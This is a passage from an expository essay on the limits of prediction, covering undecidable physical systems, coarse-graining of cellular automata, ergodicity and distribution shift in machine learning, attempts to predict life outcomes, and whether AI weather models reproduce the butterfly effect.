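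In Moore's version, each step replaces a few digits near the point and then shifts the whole string left or right. The digits near the point determine both the replacement and the direction. A *Turing machine*, the idealised computer in Turing's proof, works the same way, reading and writing symbols on an endless tape. The string of digits serves as the tape.

To turn this into a physical system, Moore sends a particle upward through a flat surface. The two coordinates of its crossing point encode the two halves of the tape. A finite number of curved mirrors then stretch or squeeze the bundle of possible paths, which shifts the digits, and send the particle back through the surface. The computation stops if the particle enters a particular region, so no algorithm can determine, for every starting point, whether the particle will ever get there. This holds even if the starting coordinates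 are exact fractions.

Undecidability is a different limit from chaos because it remains even when a forecaster knows the starting state exactly, so better measurement cannot help. The two don't have to occur together. The doubling rule is chaotic, but anyone can list all its repeating trajectories, because they come from repeating strings of digits. Moore's systems are not chaotic by the usual definition, because nearby trajectories typically separate more slowly than exponentially, yet almost every question about the systems' long-run behaviour is undecidable.

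Moore also shows that no general method can compute long-run averages, such as the Lyapunov exponent, for his systems, so statistics do not avoid the problem. For chaotic triple stars, by contrast, astronomers can predict how often each star escapes, even when they cannot follow any one triple to the end. Moore finds it plausible that three bodies under gravity can be as complex as his systems, but he does not prove it.

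A real version of the device would be a computer with very little memory. In a box one metre wide, a position accurate to the width of an atom has about 33 binary digits, so each half of the tape would have only about 33 cells.

### Fluids and materials that compute

Later researchers have constructed computers within more familiar physical theories. In 2021 Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda, Daniel Peralta-Salas and Francisco Presas designed a fluid flow that works like a Turing machine. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) recounts Miranda's explanation, which uses a rubber duck floating in the fluid. The duck's position encodes the tape, and the duck drifts into a chosen region only if the computation stops. No algorithm can therefore tell, for every starting point, whether the duck will reach that region. The fluid has no viscosity, and the original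 flow was in a curved three-dimensional space. By 2023, according to Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, the team had extended the result to ordinary space.

Another result concerns the *spectral gap*, the energy it takes to lift a material out of its lowest energy state. If any amount of energy is enough, however small, the material has no gap. In 2015, Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can determine for every material whether it has a gap, even from a complete description of how its particles interact. Their proof uses an imaginary material, a flat grid of atoms whose quantum state contains all the steps of a computation at once. They chose the interactions so that the material has a gap if the computation stops and has none if it runs forever. In 2020, Cubitt, Pérez-García and other colleagues proved the same for a chain of particles.

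Physicists may still be able to calculate the gap of a particular material, such as copper. Naoto Shiraishi and Keiji Matsumoto proved a similar result about whether energy spreads evenly through a material, and Shiraishi told Quanta that anyone who thinks "too generally" will fail.

### Predicting blocks instead of cells

Most forecasts do not need every detail. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld searched for automata that are simple to predict at a larger scale. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and replaced each block with a single cell, whose colour depended on the block's contents. Then they looked for a new rule that would predict these larger cells exactly. For every possible starting row, running the original rule for N steps and then grouping the cells had to give the same result as grouping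 them first and running the new rule once.

Rule 146 shows how this works. It turns a cell black if the pattern is 111, 100 or 001, and the rows it produces look random. Take blocks of three cells and call a block black only if all three cells are. The blocks then follow Rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black. For example, start with nine black cells in a white row, which make three black blocks. After three steps of Rule 146 the row is

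```
1 0 1 0 1 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 1 0 1
```

and only the middle block is still entirely black. A single step of Rule 128 gives the same result. The fine pattern on either side may go on to become very complicated, but solid black regions shrink at a constant rate, so their future is easy to predict.

Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic, in which a car moves one place to the right if that place is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of two and obtained a rule with three colours, which represent empty road, flowing traffic and jams. The new rule predicts where the jams will be without following each car.

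In this way Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules. They failed with Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour-reversed versions, but suspect that with more computing power they could coarse-grain these too. The total is less impressive than it sounds, because many of the 240 rules were already simple and some of the larger-scale descriptions leave out very little.

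Rule 110 was the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be provably irreducible, a term they use interchangeably with "undecidable" in their 2006 paper. They found a predictable but trivial description of it. Rule 110 never produces the pattern 01010, so a forecaster who asks only about that pattern can predict that it will be gone after one step. They got a more useful result from a universal automaton with 14 colours, designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. Its design leaves part of the rule table open, and when Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps with "no change", they found a four-colour description in which nothing ever changes. This description correctly tracks three kinds of lasting structure and ignores everything that happens around them.

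*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) concludes from work of this kind that irreducibility is "not absolute" and reflects a failure to find the relevant variables. It gives the example of air, whose pressure follows a simple law although its molecules move chaotically. Looking for such variables is good advice for many systems, but the conclusion is too strong as a general claim. Whether a program ever stops is a coarse, yes-or-no question, yet it is undecidable. So is whether a material has a spectral gap, which is a property of the whole material and not of its individual atoms. A large-scale description helps only if it is predictable and answers the forecaster's question.

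### Finite systems and single cases

All these undecidability results involve something infinite, such as an endless tape, unlimited time or unlimited precision. Without that infinite element, the problems become decidable. A ring of 300 black and white cells has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Within that many steps it must return to an earlier state and then repeat itself. An algorithm can therefore answer any question about its future by running the ring until it repeats. But 10⁹⁰ is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so in the worst case nobody could finish the calculation. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues make the same point about a system of 10²³ particles, which they call decidable but practically intractable.

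Researchers disagree about how much undecidability matters in practice. David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute told Quanta that the results are profound but "have no implications for humans", who never deal with anything infinite. Moore thinks this dismisses infinite models too easily. Climate scientists, for instance, treat the ocean as a continuous fluid because nobody can follow each molecule. Both have a point, and much depends on whether the question has a time limit. A finite calculation can predict whether the duck will reach the region within an hour, to whatever precision the forecast needs. Undecidability becomes a problem when someone wants a guarantee that the duck will never get there.

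The results also apply to whole families of problems, and a single member of a family may be easy. The Collatz rule halves a whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Applied repeatedly from 7, it reaches 1 after 16 steps. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1. John Conway proved in 1972 that no algorithm can settle such questions for all rules of this general type, but as *Exploring Collatz Dynamics with Human-LLM Collaboration* (2026) points out, this does not make the original conjecture undecidable. The paper suggests, also as a conjecture, that the rule may be computationally irreducible.

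Claims about human institutions have even less support. *Governing the Rule Space* (2026) draws on irreducibility to argue that regulators of quantum technology cannot rely on forecasts alone and should also learn from controlled trials of alternative rules. But it warns that nobody has shown that a legal system is a cellular automaton or that regulation is irreducible. Citing Israeli and Goldenfeld, it limits any claim about predictability to a particular property, starting state, context and time horizon.

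## Systems whose statistics change

Statistics can give a useful forecast even when nobody can predict a single trajectory, as they do for triple stars. Such a forecast assumes that the patterns in past data will hold in future cases. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this assumption always fails for human intelligence and its surroundings because they are non-ergodic. They conclude that machines cannot learn to reproduce that intelligence from data.

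### Two kinds of average

You can estimate how often a process is in a certain state by following one copy of it for a long time, which gives a *time average*, or by looking at many copies at one moment, which gives an *ensemble average*. A process is *ergodic* if the two agree.

The doubling rule, which doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part, is ergodic. If you start many copies at numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, half of them are below one half at every step. For almost every starting number, a single copy also spends half its time below one half. One exception is 1/7, which leads to 2/7, 4/7 and back to 1/7, so two numbers out of three are below one half. But the probability of picking an exception at random is zero. Because the rule is also chaotic, a forecaster can know how often the number will be below one half in the next million steps without knowing where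 it will be at step 100.

George Birkhoff proved the general theorem in 1931. Let T be the rule that takes each state to the next, and let μ assign a probability to each region of phase space. Birkhoff assumed that T preserves μ, meaning that copies spread out according to μ at one step are still spread out that way at the next. Such a system is ergodic if nobody can split its phase space into two regions, both with positive probability, that trajectories never leave. In that case, for any quantity f with a finite average and almost every starting state x,

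lim (n → ∞) (1/n) [f(x) + f(Tx) + … + f(Tⁿ⁻¹x)] = ∫ f dμ

The left side is the time average and the right side is the ensemble average.

A process can be non-ergodic even if its statistics never change. Suppose a bag holds two bent coins, one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 10 per cent of the time, and one coin is drawn at random and tossed forever. The average over all possible draws is 50 per cent heads, but any long series of tosses comes out near 90 or 10 per cent. After a few dozen tosses, an observer can tell which coin was drawn and predict the frequency of heads from then on.

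### A gamble with a misleading average

Landgrebe and Smith take their own example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. A player tosses a fair coin again and again. Heads multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The ensemble average grows by 5 per cent a round:

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

In a long series, however, a player gets about as many heads as tails. One head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, or √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, so a typical player loses about 5 per cent a round.

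Suppose everyone starts with $100 and repeatedly tosses a coin, gaining 50 per cent on heads and losing 40 per cent on tails. After two rounds the four equally likely results are $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is $110.25, but three players out of four have lost money. After 100 rounds the average is about $13,000, while a player with 50 heads and 50 tails has 52 cents. Only about 14 per cent of players finish ahead, and more than half of the average comes from the one player in 60,000 or so who throws at least 71 heads. As *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) explains, a few players with exponentially growing wealth dominate the average while almost everyone else ends up with almost nothing.

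The gamble is non-ergodic, but it has an exact model, so anyone can calculate the probability of any result after any number of rounds. These figures come from that calculation. Whether a process counts as ergodic also depends on which quantity you measure, and the gamble becomes ergodic if you follow the logarithm of wealth instead of wealth itself. Heads adds 0.405 to the logarithm and tails subtracts 0.511, so the average change over all players is −0.053 per round. Almost every player's own long-run average approaches the same number. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) shows that this holds for gambles that multiply wealth in this way.

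Landgrebe and Smith reply that this simple example does not generalise to real complex systems, which they say nobody can model as regular, recurring patterns. They are right that taking logarithms does not always help. *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries* (2021) finds that no transformation of wealth makes the growth rate ergodic in lotteries with a random payment date. But these lotteries also have known rules, from which anyone can work out both averages. If real complex systems are harder to model, the reason must be that nobody knows their rules or that the rules change, since a difference between the two averages does not by itself make a system hard to model.

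### Training data and future cases

Suppose a bank trains a model f to predict from a loan applicant's details, x, whether the applicant will repay, y. A *loss function* ℓ scores each prediction, for example 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. The *empirical risk* is the average loss over the n cases in the bank's records:

R̂ₙ(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The bank cares more about the *true risk*, which is the expected loss on a new case drawn from a probability distribution D:

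R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from D

If the bank keeps some of its records out of training and can treat them as independent draws from D, the empirical risk on those records approaches the true risk as their number grows. If a recession then changes who repays, new applicants no longer come from D. This is called *distribution shift*, and the error rate the bank measured may no longer apply.

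Landgrebe and Smith claim that if the process behind the data is non-ergodic, the distribution in use differs from the one in training, so low empirical risk does not guarantee future performance. They add that this always holds for human intelligence. They are right that a guarantee for one distribution does not automatically carry over to another, but non-ergodicity does not imply distribution shift. Before anyone draws one of the two bent coins, the probability of heads is the same for the thousandth toss as for the first. Distribution shift can also occur when a process is ergodic. An economy that switches at random between long booms and long slumps may be ergodic over many centuries, but a bank that trained its model in a boom will still meet different borrowers in a slump.

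The two properties are related, because observing one history of a non-ergodic process may be little help in predicting another. A forecaster who has seen only the first coin will predict the second badly. The remedy is to collect data from many histories. Doctors can do this by studying many patients, but economists have only one history of the world economy.

The definitions in the 2026 paper do not separate the two properties. The first two definitions are standard and apply only to systems whose rule preserves the probabilities, meaning that a system that starts with distribution μ keeps that distribution at every later step. The third definition, of a non-ergodic process, drops this condition and so also covers processes whose statistics change.

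The paper's example of ergodicity is a bottle of water at rest, in which each particle will eventually return to exactly the same position. This property is closer to *recurrence*. Poincaré proved that almost every trajectory of a system that preserves a finite total probability returns arbitrarily close to its start, whether or not the system is ergodic. The paper then describes each molecule as equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle, which is closer to the usual meaning of ergodicity.

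Landgrebe and Smith write distribution shift as D₁ ∪ D₀ ≠ D₀, where D₀ is the training distribution and D₁ the one in use. Because a union is an operation on sets, the formula makes sense only if D₀ and D₁ stand for sets of possible cases. It then means that the model will encounter kinds of cases that were missing from its training. The formula leaves out another common form of distribution shift, in which the same kinds of cases appear in different proportions, and neither form follows from non-ergodicity.

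Some guarantees survive a shift. If each loss lies between 0 and 1, and no set of cases becomes more or less probable by more than δ, then

R₁(f) ≤ R₀(f) + δ

where R₀ is the true risk before the shift and R₁ the true risk after it. If a model is wrong in 2 per cent of cases and δ is 5 per cent, it will be wrong in at most 7 per cent. Vitaly Kuznetsov and Mehryar Mohri, whom *Empirical risk minimization and complexity of dynamical models* (2016) cites, proved more elaborate bounds for certain processes whose statistics change over time. *State space models, emergence, and ergodicity* (2024) proves that a learner can succeed on a simple non-ergodic system, in which some random shocks never die away, once its model has enough parameters.

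Such results are useful only if someone knows how large the shift can be or what kind of process produces the data. Nobody can predict how much people's habits, laws and language will change over the next ten years. Landgrebe and Smith's doubts about guarantees are therefore reasonable, but for a reason unrelated to ergodicity.

A model without a guarantee may still work. In *Limited structural reliability in public educational prediction benchmarks*, models trained on some groups of students predicted results for others. In one dataset every model did far worse than guessing the average, and in another the models did no better than that. In a third, a linear model failed but a model built from many decision trees kept some of its accuracy. Three of the seven datasets passed all four of the paper's reliability checks.

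Landgrebe and Smith go further, claiming that all organisms and all of inanimate nature generate non-ergodic behaviour and that mathematical models cannot capture it. But they also class the solar system as a logic system, and astronomers have computed planetary orbits that are accurate over tens of millions of years. If the planets are non-ergodic, a non-ergodic system can have a very good model.

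### Predicting life at fifteen

Human lives are closer to what Landgrebe and Smith mean by a real complex system, and researchers have tested how well models predict them. The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, describe. It used a study that followed children born in large American cities around the year 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. The organisers gave researchers 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. The task was to predict six outcomes at age 15:

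- the child's school grades
- the child's "grit", or perseverance
- eviction of the family
- material hardship in the household
- whether the child's main caregiver had lost a job
- whether that caregiver had taken part in job training

Participants could see the outcomes for half of the families and had to predict the others. The organisers scored the predictions by R², which compares a model's squared errors with those of someone who guesses the training average every time:

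R² = 1 − (squared error of the model) / (squared error of guessing the average)

The score is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one no better than the guess. Of the 160 teams that submitted valid predictions, the best reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A benchmark with four variables did almost as well as the best teams and better than many other teams. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, plus an earlier measure of the outcome, or something close to it, from age nine.

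The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and they tended to be wrong about the same families. Combining the predictions hardly improved accuracy. A better algorithm is therefore unlikely to predict much more accurately from these data. Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, suggested in a Princeton SPIA (2020) article that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories lack important variables.

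Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions of grades had failed. They divide the expected squared error into two parts. X stands for everything the study recorded about a child, Y for the child's grades and f for the model:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

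The first part is *irreducible error*, the variation in grades among children whose records are identical. No model that uses the same records can remove it. The second part is *learning error*, the error due to the difference between the model's prediction and the true average grade for children with those records.

The interviews suggested several sources of irreducible error. Some events happened after the last measurement at age nine. A girl whom the researchers call Bella had a happy childhood, but her father died, her mother became depressed and her schoolwork suffered. Charles, who went to school online, spent one term working in the basement, where he often played video games. The model had predicted an average grade of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but he reported 1.75 that term. His grades recovered after his mother banned him from the basement.

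In other cases the information existed earlier but the survey missed it. Lola had an elderly neighbour who got her ready for school every morning, and her grades were better than predicted. Hennessey described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the lowest of four options, which could not convey that the two fought physically and that her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers found them after they knew the outcomes, so we cannot conclude that a model with the extra facts would have predicted the grades. The interviews also did not reveal any small set of missing variables that would have made a large difference.

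Learning error is hard to reduce because the study has so many variables and so few families. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two possible values, there would be far more combinations of values than people who have ever lived. An expert might select 1,000 variables and allow only effects of single variables and pairs, but that would still leave 500,500 numbers to estimate from 2,121 training cases. Adding families would reduce only the learning error. Measuring more variables could reduce the irreducible error, but it would make learning harder.

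Most outcomes in the study are hard to predict, not just the six. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes and trained up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over a single-variable model was 0.01. A few outcomes were much easier to predict, such as whether the caregiver was married to the child's other parent (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). Scores that combine several survey questions were somewhat more predictable than other outcomes, perhaps because random errors in the separate answers partly cancel out.

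### Whole countries as training data

Government registers cover far more people than any survey. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) used Danish registers of about 6 million people, which record health, work and income to the day. They turned each life into a sequence of events and trained a *transformer*, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to predict which people aged 30 to 55 would die within four years. They conclude that accurate predictions of individual lives are possible. Their model scored 0.41 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This was a real improvement of 11 per cent over the methods they compared it with, but many of the individual predictions must still have been wrong.

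Results for other outcomes are mixed. *LifeSentence* (2026) reports that a language model trained on the life histories of about 65,000 people outperformed traditional models across 18 tasks, though that alone does not mean its predictions were accurate. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* describes an attempt to predict people's age at death mainly from their social background. The best R² was 0.013, and most predictions fell between 76 and 82.

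In a Dutch challenge that offered both kinds of data, 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023 (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026, *Births are difficult to predict*). One set of models used registers covering nearly 6 million people, and the other used a survey with known outcomes for 1,382. The organisers scored the models by F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the people who had a child and raises few false alarms. The best survey model scored 0.76 and the best register model 0.59. Births were more common in the survey sample, which makes a high score easier to reach, but after the organisers corrected for this, the survey model still scored slightly higher, at 0.63.

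The best register model, which combined many decision trees, identified 64 per cent of the people who had a child, but 45 per cent of the people it identified did not have one. A transformer and a language model both scored 0.57, slightly below the best model. Training the best model on more than about 100,000 people hardly improved it. The survey models had a different advantage, because the survey had asked people whether they intended to have a child. A model that used only that answer scored 0.64, higher than most of the survey models.

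Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the error is due to chance. They simulated a population in which everyone sticks to their plans, and gave the model each person's age, plans and partnership status. Chance determined only how long a couple took to conceive, whether the pregnancy led to a birth and whether contraception failed. The model scored between 0.86 and 0.94 for a sample like the survey's, so chance in conception and pregnancy explains part of the gap between 0.76 and a perfect score. The rest comes from missing information, imperfect methods and chance in other parts of life, such as meeting a partner or losing a job.

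The training and test cases in the American and Dutch challenges came from the same populations and the same years, so distribution shift cannot explain much of the error, and neither challenge tests Landgrebe and Smith's claim that models fail when the statistics change. Sivak and colleagues propose repeating the Dutch challenge with later groups of residents. If researchers also tested the original models on those groups, they could measure how much accuracy the models lose as Dutch society changes.

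## Approximating a system and reproducing it

The models in the Dutch fertility challenge had one task, to predict each person's outcome correctly. Following a single trajectory like this is the most familiar standard for judging a model, but people also use two others. One is whether the model matches the system's long-run statistics. A climate model should match how often it rains in Lisbon in March, even though it doesn't forecast the weather for next Tuesday. The other is whether the model copies the system's mechanism and so responds to a change as the system would, which is usually necessary for predicting what would happen under new conditions.

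A model can meet one of these standards and fail the others. Boekholt's least precise calculations, for example, gave wrong results for many individual triple stars but got the statistics right. A weather model with perfect physics reproduces the mechanism, but it can't predict tomorrow's weather if it starts from last year's observations. To check the mechanism, researchers usually have to disturb both the model and the system and compare their responses, because two systems that work differently can behave alike until they are disturbed.

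### Simulation and emulation

Rapaport describes a system's behaviour as a function f that turns inputs into outputs. A machine *simulates* that behaviour if it also computes f, by whatever method. It *emulates* the behaviour if it computes f in the same way as the original, for example with the same algorithm and perhaps the same data structures. Any two programs that alphabetize names therefore simulate each other, but neither emulates the other if one repeatedly swaps neighbouring names and the other sorts each half of the list and then merges the halves. Rapaport treats simulation and emulation as the ends of a spectrum, with many degrees of detail in between.

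Landgrebe and Smith define a simulation as a model that imitates how a process unfolds, so that anyone who enters the initial state can infer the final one. They define an emulation as one entity's imitation of another's behaviour. Rapaport thinks these definitions match his own. But Landgrebe and Smith's definition of emulation puts no condition on how the imitation works, so it also covers much of what Rapaport calls simulation. When they write that general machine intelligence requires an emulation of the human neurocognitive system, they could therefore mean an imitation of its behaviour or of its inner workings.

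A copy may also have to match one particular original, or only belong to the same kind. In Simon's example, a *token-level* model of a hurricane reproduces one specific storm accurately enough to predict where and when it will reach land. A *type-level* model produces storms with the general profile of hurricanes. It may be impossible to predict a landfall to the minute or the square mile, but meteorologists can still build type-level models. Simon argues that if complex systems resist accurate modelling, as Landgrebe and Smith claim, this rules out only token-level emulation. He grants that someone would still have to show that type-level emulation is possible for a system with human-level intelligence.

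### Computed paths and true ones

A computer simulation of a chaotic system soon leaves the trajectory it was meant to follow, because rounding errors grow like any other errors. It may still stay close to another true trajectory that starts from a slightly different state. Mathematicians call this *shadowing*.

The doubling rule shows how it works. Treat the numbers from 0 to 1 as a circle, with 1 joined to 0, and suppose that the computer makes an error eₙ of at most ε at each step:

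yₙ₊₁ = 2yₙ + eₙ (without the whole part)

A true trajectory that starts at y₀ will soon be far from the computed one, because the first error doubles at every later step. Start the true trajectory instead at

x₀ = y₀ + e₀/2 + e₁/4 + e₂/8 + …

This starting point contains a small correction for every future error, and the doubling enlarges each correction to the right size by the time the error occurs. After n steps, the gap between the true path and the computed one is eₙ/2 + eₙ₊₁/4 + eₙ₊₂/8 + …, which is never more than ε. The computed path therefore stays close to a true path however long the computation runs. But nobody could use x₀ to make a forecast, because finding it requires knowing all the errors the computer has yet to make.

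Dmitri Anosov and Rufus Bowen proved that shadowing works in every system that stretches and squeezes its phase space uniformly enough. In other systems it can fail. Under the rule x → 4x(1 − x), a number between 0 and 1 always stays in that range. If an error pushes the value up to 1.001, the next values are about −0.004, −0.016 and −0.065, and the computed path heads towards minus infinity. No true path stays between 0 and 1 for a long time and then leaves, so no true path shadows the computed one.

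A true trajectory that shadows a computed path perfectly can still be unrepresentative of the system. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 53 binary digits of a number, and each doubling removes one. After fifty-odd steps, a typical computed path of the doubling rule therefore reaches exactly 0 and stays there. This path is a true trajectory, but its statistics are wrong, because almost every real starting number leads to a path that spends half its time above one half.

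### Why weather forecasts may run out

In the chaotic systems of the earlier sections, a more precise measurement always extends the forecast, if only by a little. But in 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz used a simplified model of turbulence to argue that weather forecasts cannot extend past a finite limit, however small the initial error. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, use the term "butterfly effect" only for this stronger limit.

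Lorenz's argument is about how errors spread from small eddies to larger ones. At scales below about 400 km, the wind speed across an eddy of size L is roughly proportional to L^(1/3). The time the eddy takes to turn over is its size divided by its speed, which is proportional to L^(2/3). Halving the size therefore multiplies the time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. Suppose, for illustration, that an error takes 10 hours to spread from eddies of 200 km to eddies of 400 km. It then takes 6.3 hours to get from 100 km to 200 km, 4.0 hours from 50 km to 100 km, and so on. An error that starts in infinitely small eddies reaches 400 km after

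10 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 10 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 27 hours

An error that starts in eddies of 3 km takes 26 hours. Measuring everything smaller than 3 km perfectly would therefore give the forecaster one more hour.

The result depends on how the turnover time changes with size. In larger weather systems, wind speed is roughly proportional to size, so every step takes about the same time and the sum grows without limit. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, also point out that Lorenz's 1969 model left out important atmospheric processes, as Lorenz later acknowledged. They trace the familiar two-week limit to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, which extrapolated from an early global model in which errors doubled every five days.

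More realistic models have given similar or slightly longer limits. In simulations that resolve individual storms, two nearly identical runs become as different as they can get after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics. Ensemble forecasts, which average many runs, keep some skill for up to about 23 days. In the storm-resolving simulations, tiny differences first grow in storm clouds, whose pattern becomes completely different within 6 to 12 hours. The differences then spread outwards as waves in the air and finally grow into differences between whole weather systems.

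Today's forecasts skip the first two stages because they start with large errors in the large-scale weather, and these errors double about once a day. According to Selz and Craig, the butterfly effect would become the main limit only if starting errors fell to about a tenth of their present size. A 2019 study cited by Vonich and Hakim estimates that such a reduction would extend useful mid-latitude forecasts to about 15 days.

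### Forecasting from past weather

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves the equations of fluid motion from one moment to the next, with approximate formulas for clouds and other processes that the grid is too coarse to show. A learned model replaces all this with a neural network N, which takes the state of the atmosphere x and returns the state a fixed time later, usually 6 to 24 hours:

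x(t + Δt) = N(x(t))

Researchers train the network on about 40 years of *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a conventional model. Training adjusts the network until its output is as close as possible to what came next in the reanalysis. To forecast ten days ahead in six-hour steps, the computer runs the network 40 times, using each output as the next input.

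Some earlier researchers thought forecasting from data alone was hopeless. One estimate was that forecasters would need 10³⁰ years of records, on the assumption that they would look for a past day almost identical to today. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that neural networks avoid much of this problem by fitting a smooth rule to all the days at once.

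Learned weather models have performed very well. In *GraphCast* (2022), the learned model of that name outperformed the best conventional single-forecast system on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures and made a ten-day forecast in under a minute. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that learned models have outperformed leading conventional ones for up to ten days ahead and run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. Leading forecasting centres have begun to use learned models, and *AICON* (2026) describes one that is in operation.

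### Forecasts that start almost alike

A good forecast does not show that a model copies the atmosphere's mechanism. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) tested this by making tiny changes to the starting state and comparing how Pangu-Weather, a learned model, and ICON, a conventional one, responded. All the forecasts began on 26 June 2021, when strong storms were forming over North America, and ran for three days.

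Selz and Craig first gave each model a set of slightly different starting states that covered the uncertainty in current measurements. Then they made the differences a thousand times smaller. They used the variance of the wind high in the atmosphere to measure how far apart the forecasts were at each hour. Most sets contained 50 forecasts, but the set for ICON at its finest resolution, a 2.5 km grid, was limited to five. Those five took 1.3 million hours of processor time, while a full set with Pangu took 16 hours.

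The two models forecast about equally well. After three days, the typical wind error was between 4.6 and 4.9 metres per second in every set of forecasts, and Pangu's was slightly the smallest. When the starting conditions differed by the usual amount, the forecasts also spread apart at similar rates in both models, although Pangu's spread was about half of ICON's by the end.

When the starting differences were tiny, the variance in the finest version of ICON grew about a hundred thousand times larger within 12 hours. In Pangu it only tripled in three days, which left it five orders of magnitude below ICON's. Anyone who relied on Pangu would conclude that better measurements could extend weather forecasts without limit.

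The test compares Pangu with ICON, another model, rather than with the real atmosphere. Selz and Craig point out that nobody can observe the butterfly effect directly, since that would take a second Earth identical to ours except for one small disturbance. This also suggests why Pangu lacks the effect. The reanalysis it was trained on contains errors much larger than the tiny differences in the test, so the network never had examples of how such differences grow. The failure need not make today's forecasts worse, because errors in their starting conditions are still so large that the butterfly effect makes little difference on average.

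In 2026, Selz and Craig repeated the test with six learned models of different designs. Some showed no fast growth. Others did, but the growth was spread evenly over the map instead of concentrated where it was raining, and it stopped far below the level that real differences would reach. In two models, the growth came from numerical noise and disappeared when the researchers ran the models on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip.

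Chen and colleagues tested four newer models trained to produce a realistic range of forecasts. In all four, uncertainty about the large-scale weather grew at a realistic rate. The evidence on small scales is weaker than their conclusion suggests. Three of the models started with as much small-scale spread as the atmosphere allows, so it had no room to grow. The fourth, NeuralGCM, started well below that level but did not show the expected growth. All these tests also used the same starting date.

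### Why coarse data can give better forecasts

Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a connection between the accuracy of learned models and the missing butterfly effect. They used the Lorenz 96 equations, in which eight slow variables represent large-scale weather and each is coupled to 32 fast variables that represent small-scale processes. They trained identical networks on different versions of the data. Some received every variable at every time step of the simulation, while others received only the slow variables at every tenth step, which is closer to the situation of a real weather model.

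The networks with complete data behaved much more like the equations. Tiny differences grew very fast, and the Lyapunov exponents were about right. But these networks forecast the slow variables with errors about seven times as large as those of the networks with coarse data. In the coarse-data networks, errors in the slow variables grew at about an eighth of the true rate. These networks were still chaotic, but they lacked the fast variables through which errors enter the real system. The rule they had fitted already included the average effect of those variables. Coarse-graining can make a system easier to predict, as it did with the traffic jams of Rule 184, but here it also hid how sensitive the full system is.

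The same group trained networks to run the weather backwards. A conventional model fails at this almost at once, because processes such as friction smooth out small differences when time runs forward and amplify them when it is reversed. A network trained on reanalysis data gave useful forecasts for 9.1 days into the future and useful reconstructions for 6.5 days into the past. Its rule must therefore differ from the physical one in an important way. Other tests show that learned models capture parts of the atmosphere's dynamics, so Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not conclude that these models treat the weather like a video that can play in either direction.

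Pangu allows a similar comparison because its developers released separate networks for steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. The 24-hour network gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days and shows no butterfly effect. In the 1-hour network, tiny differences grow fast, but its forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days. This fits the explanation from Lorenz 96, though part of the loss may simply be accumulated error, since the 1-hour network has to run 24 times for each day of the forecast and each run adds its own error. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also found that the 1-hour network produces too much variation at the smallest scales, and they do not claim that its fast growth of differences is the real butterfly effect.

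### Thirty days with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit by searching for a starting state from which GraphCast, a learned model, would follow the real weather for much longer. They ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error, and adjusted the numbers slightly. They repeated this many times, first over two days and then over longer and longer periods.

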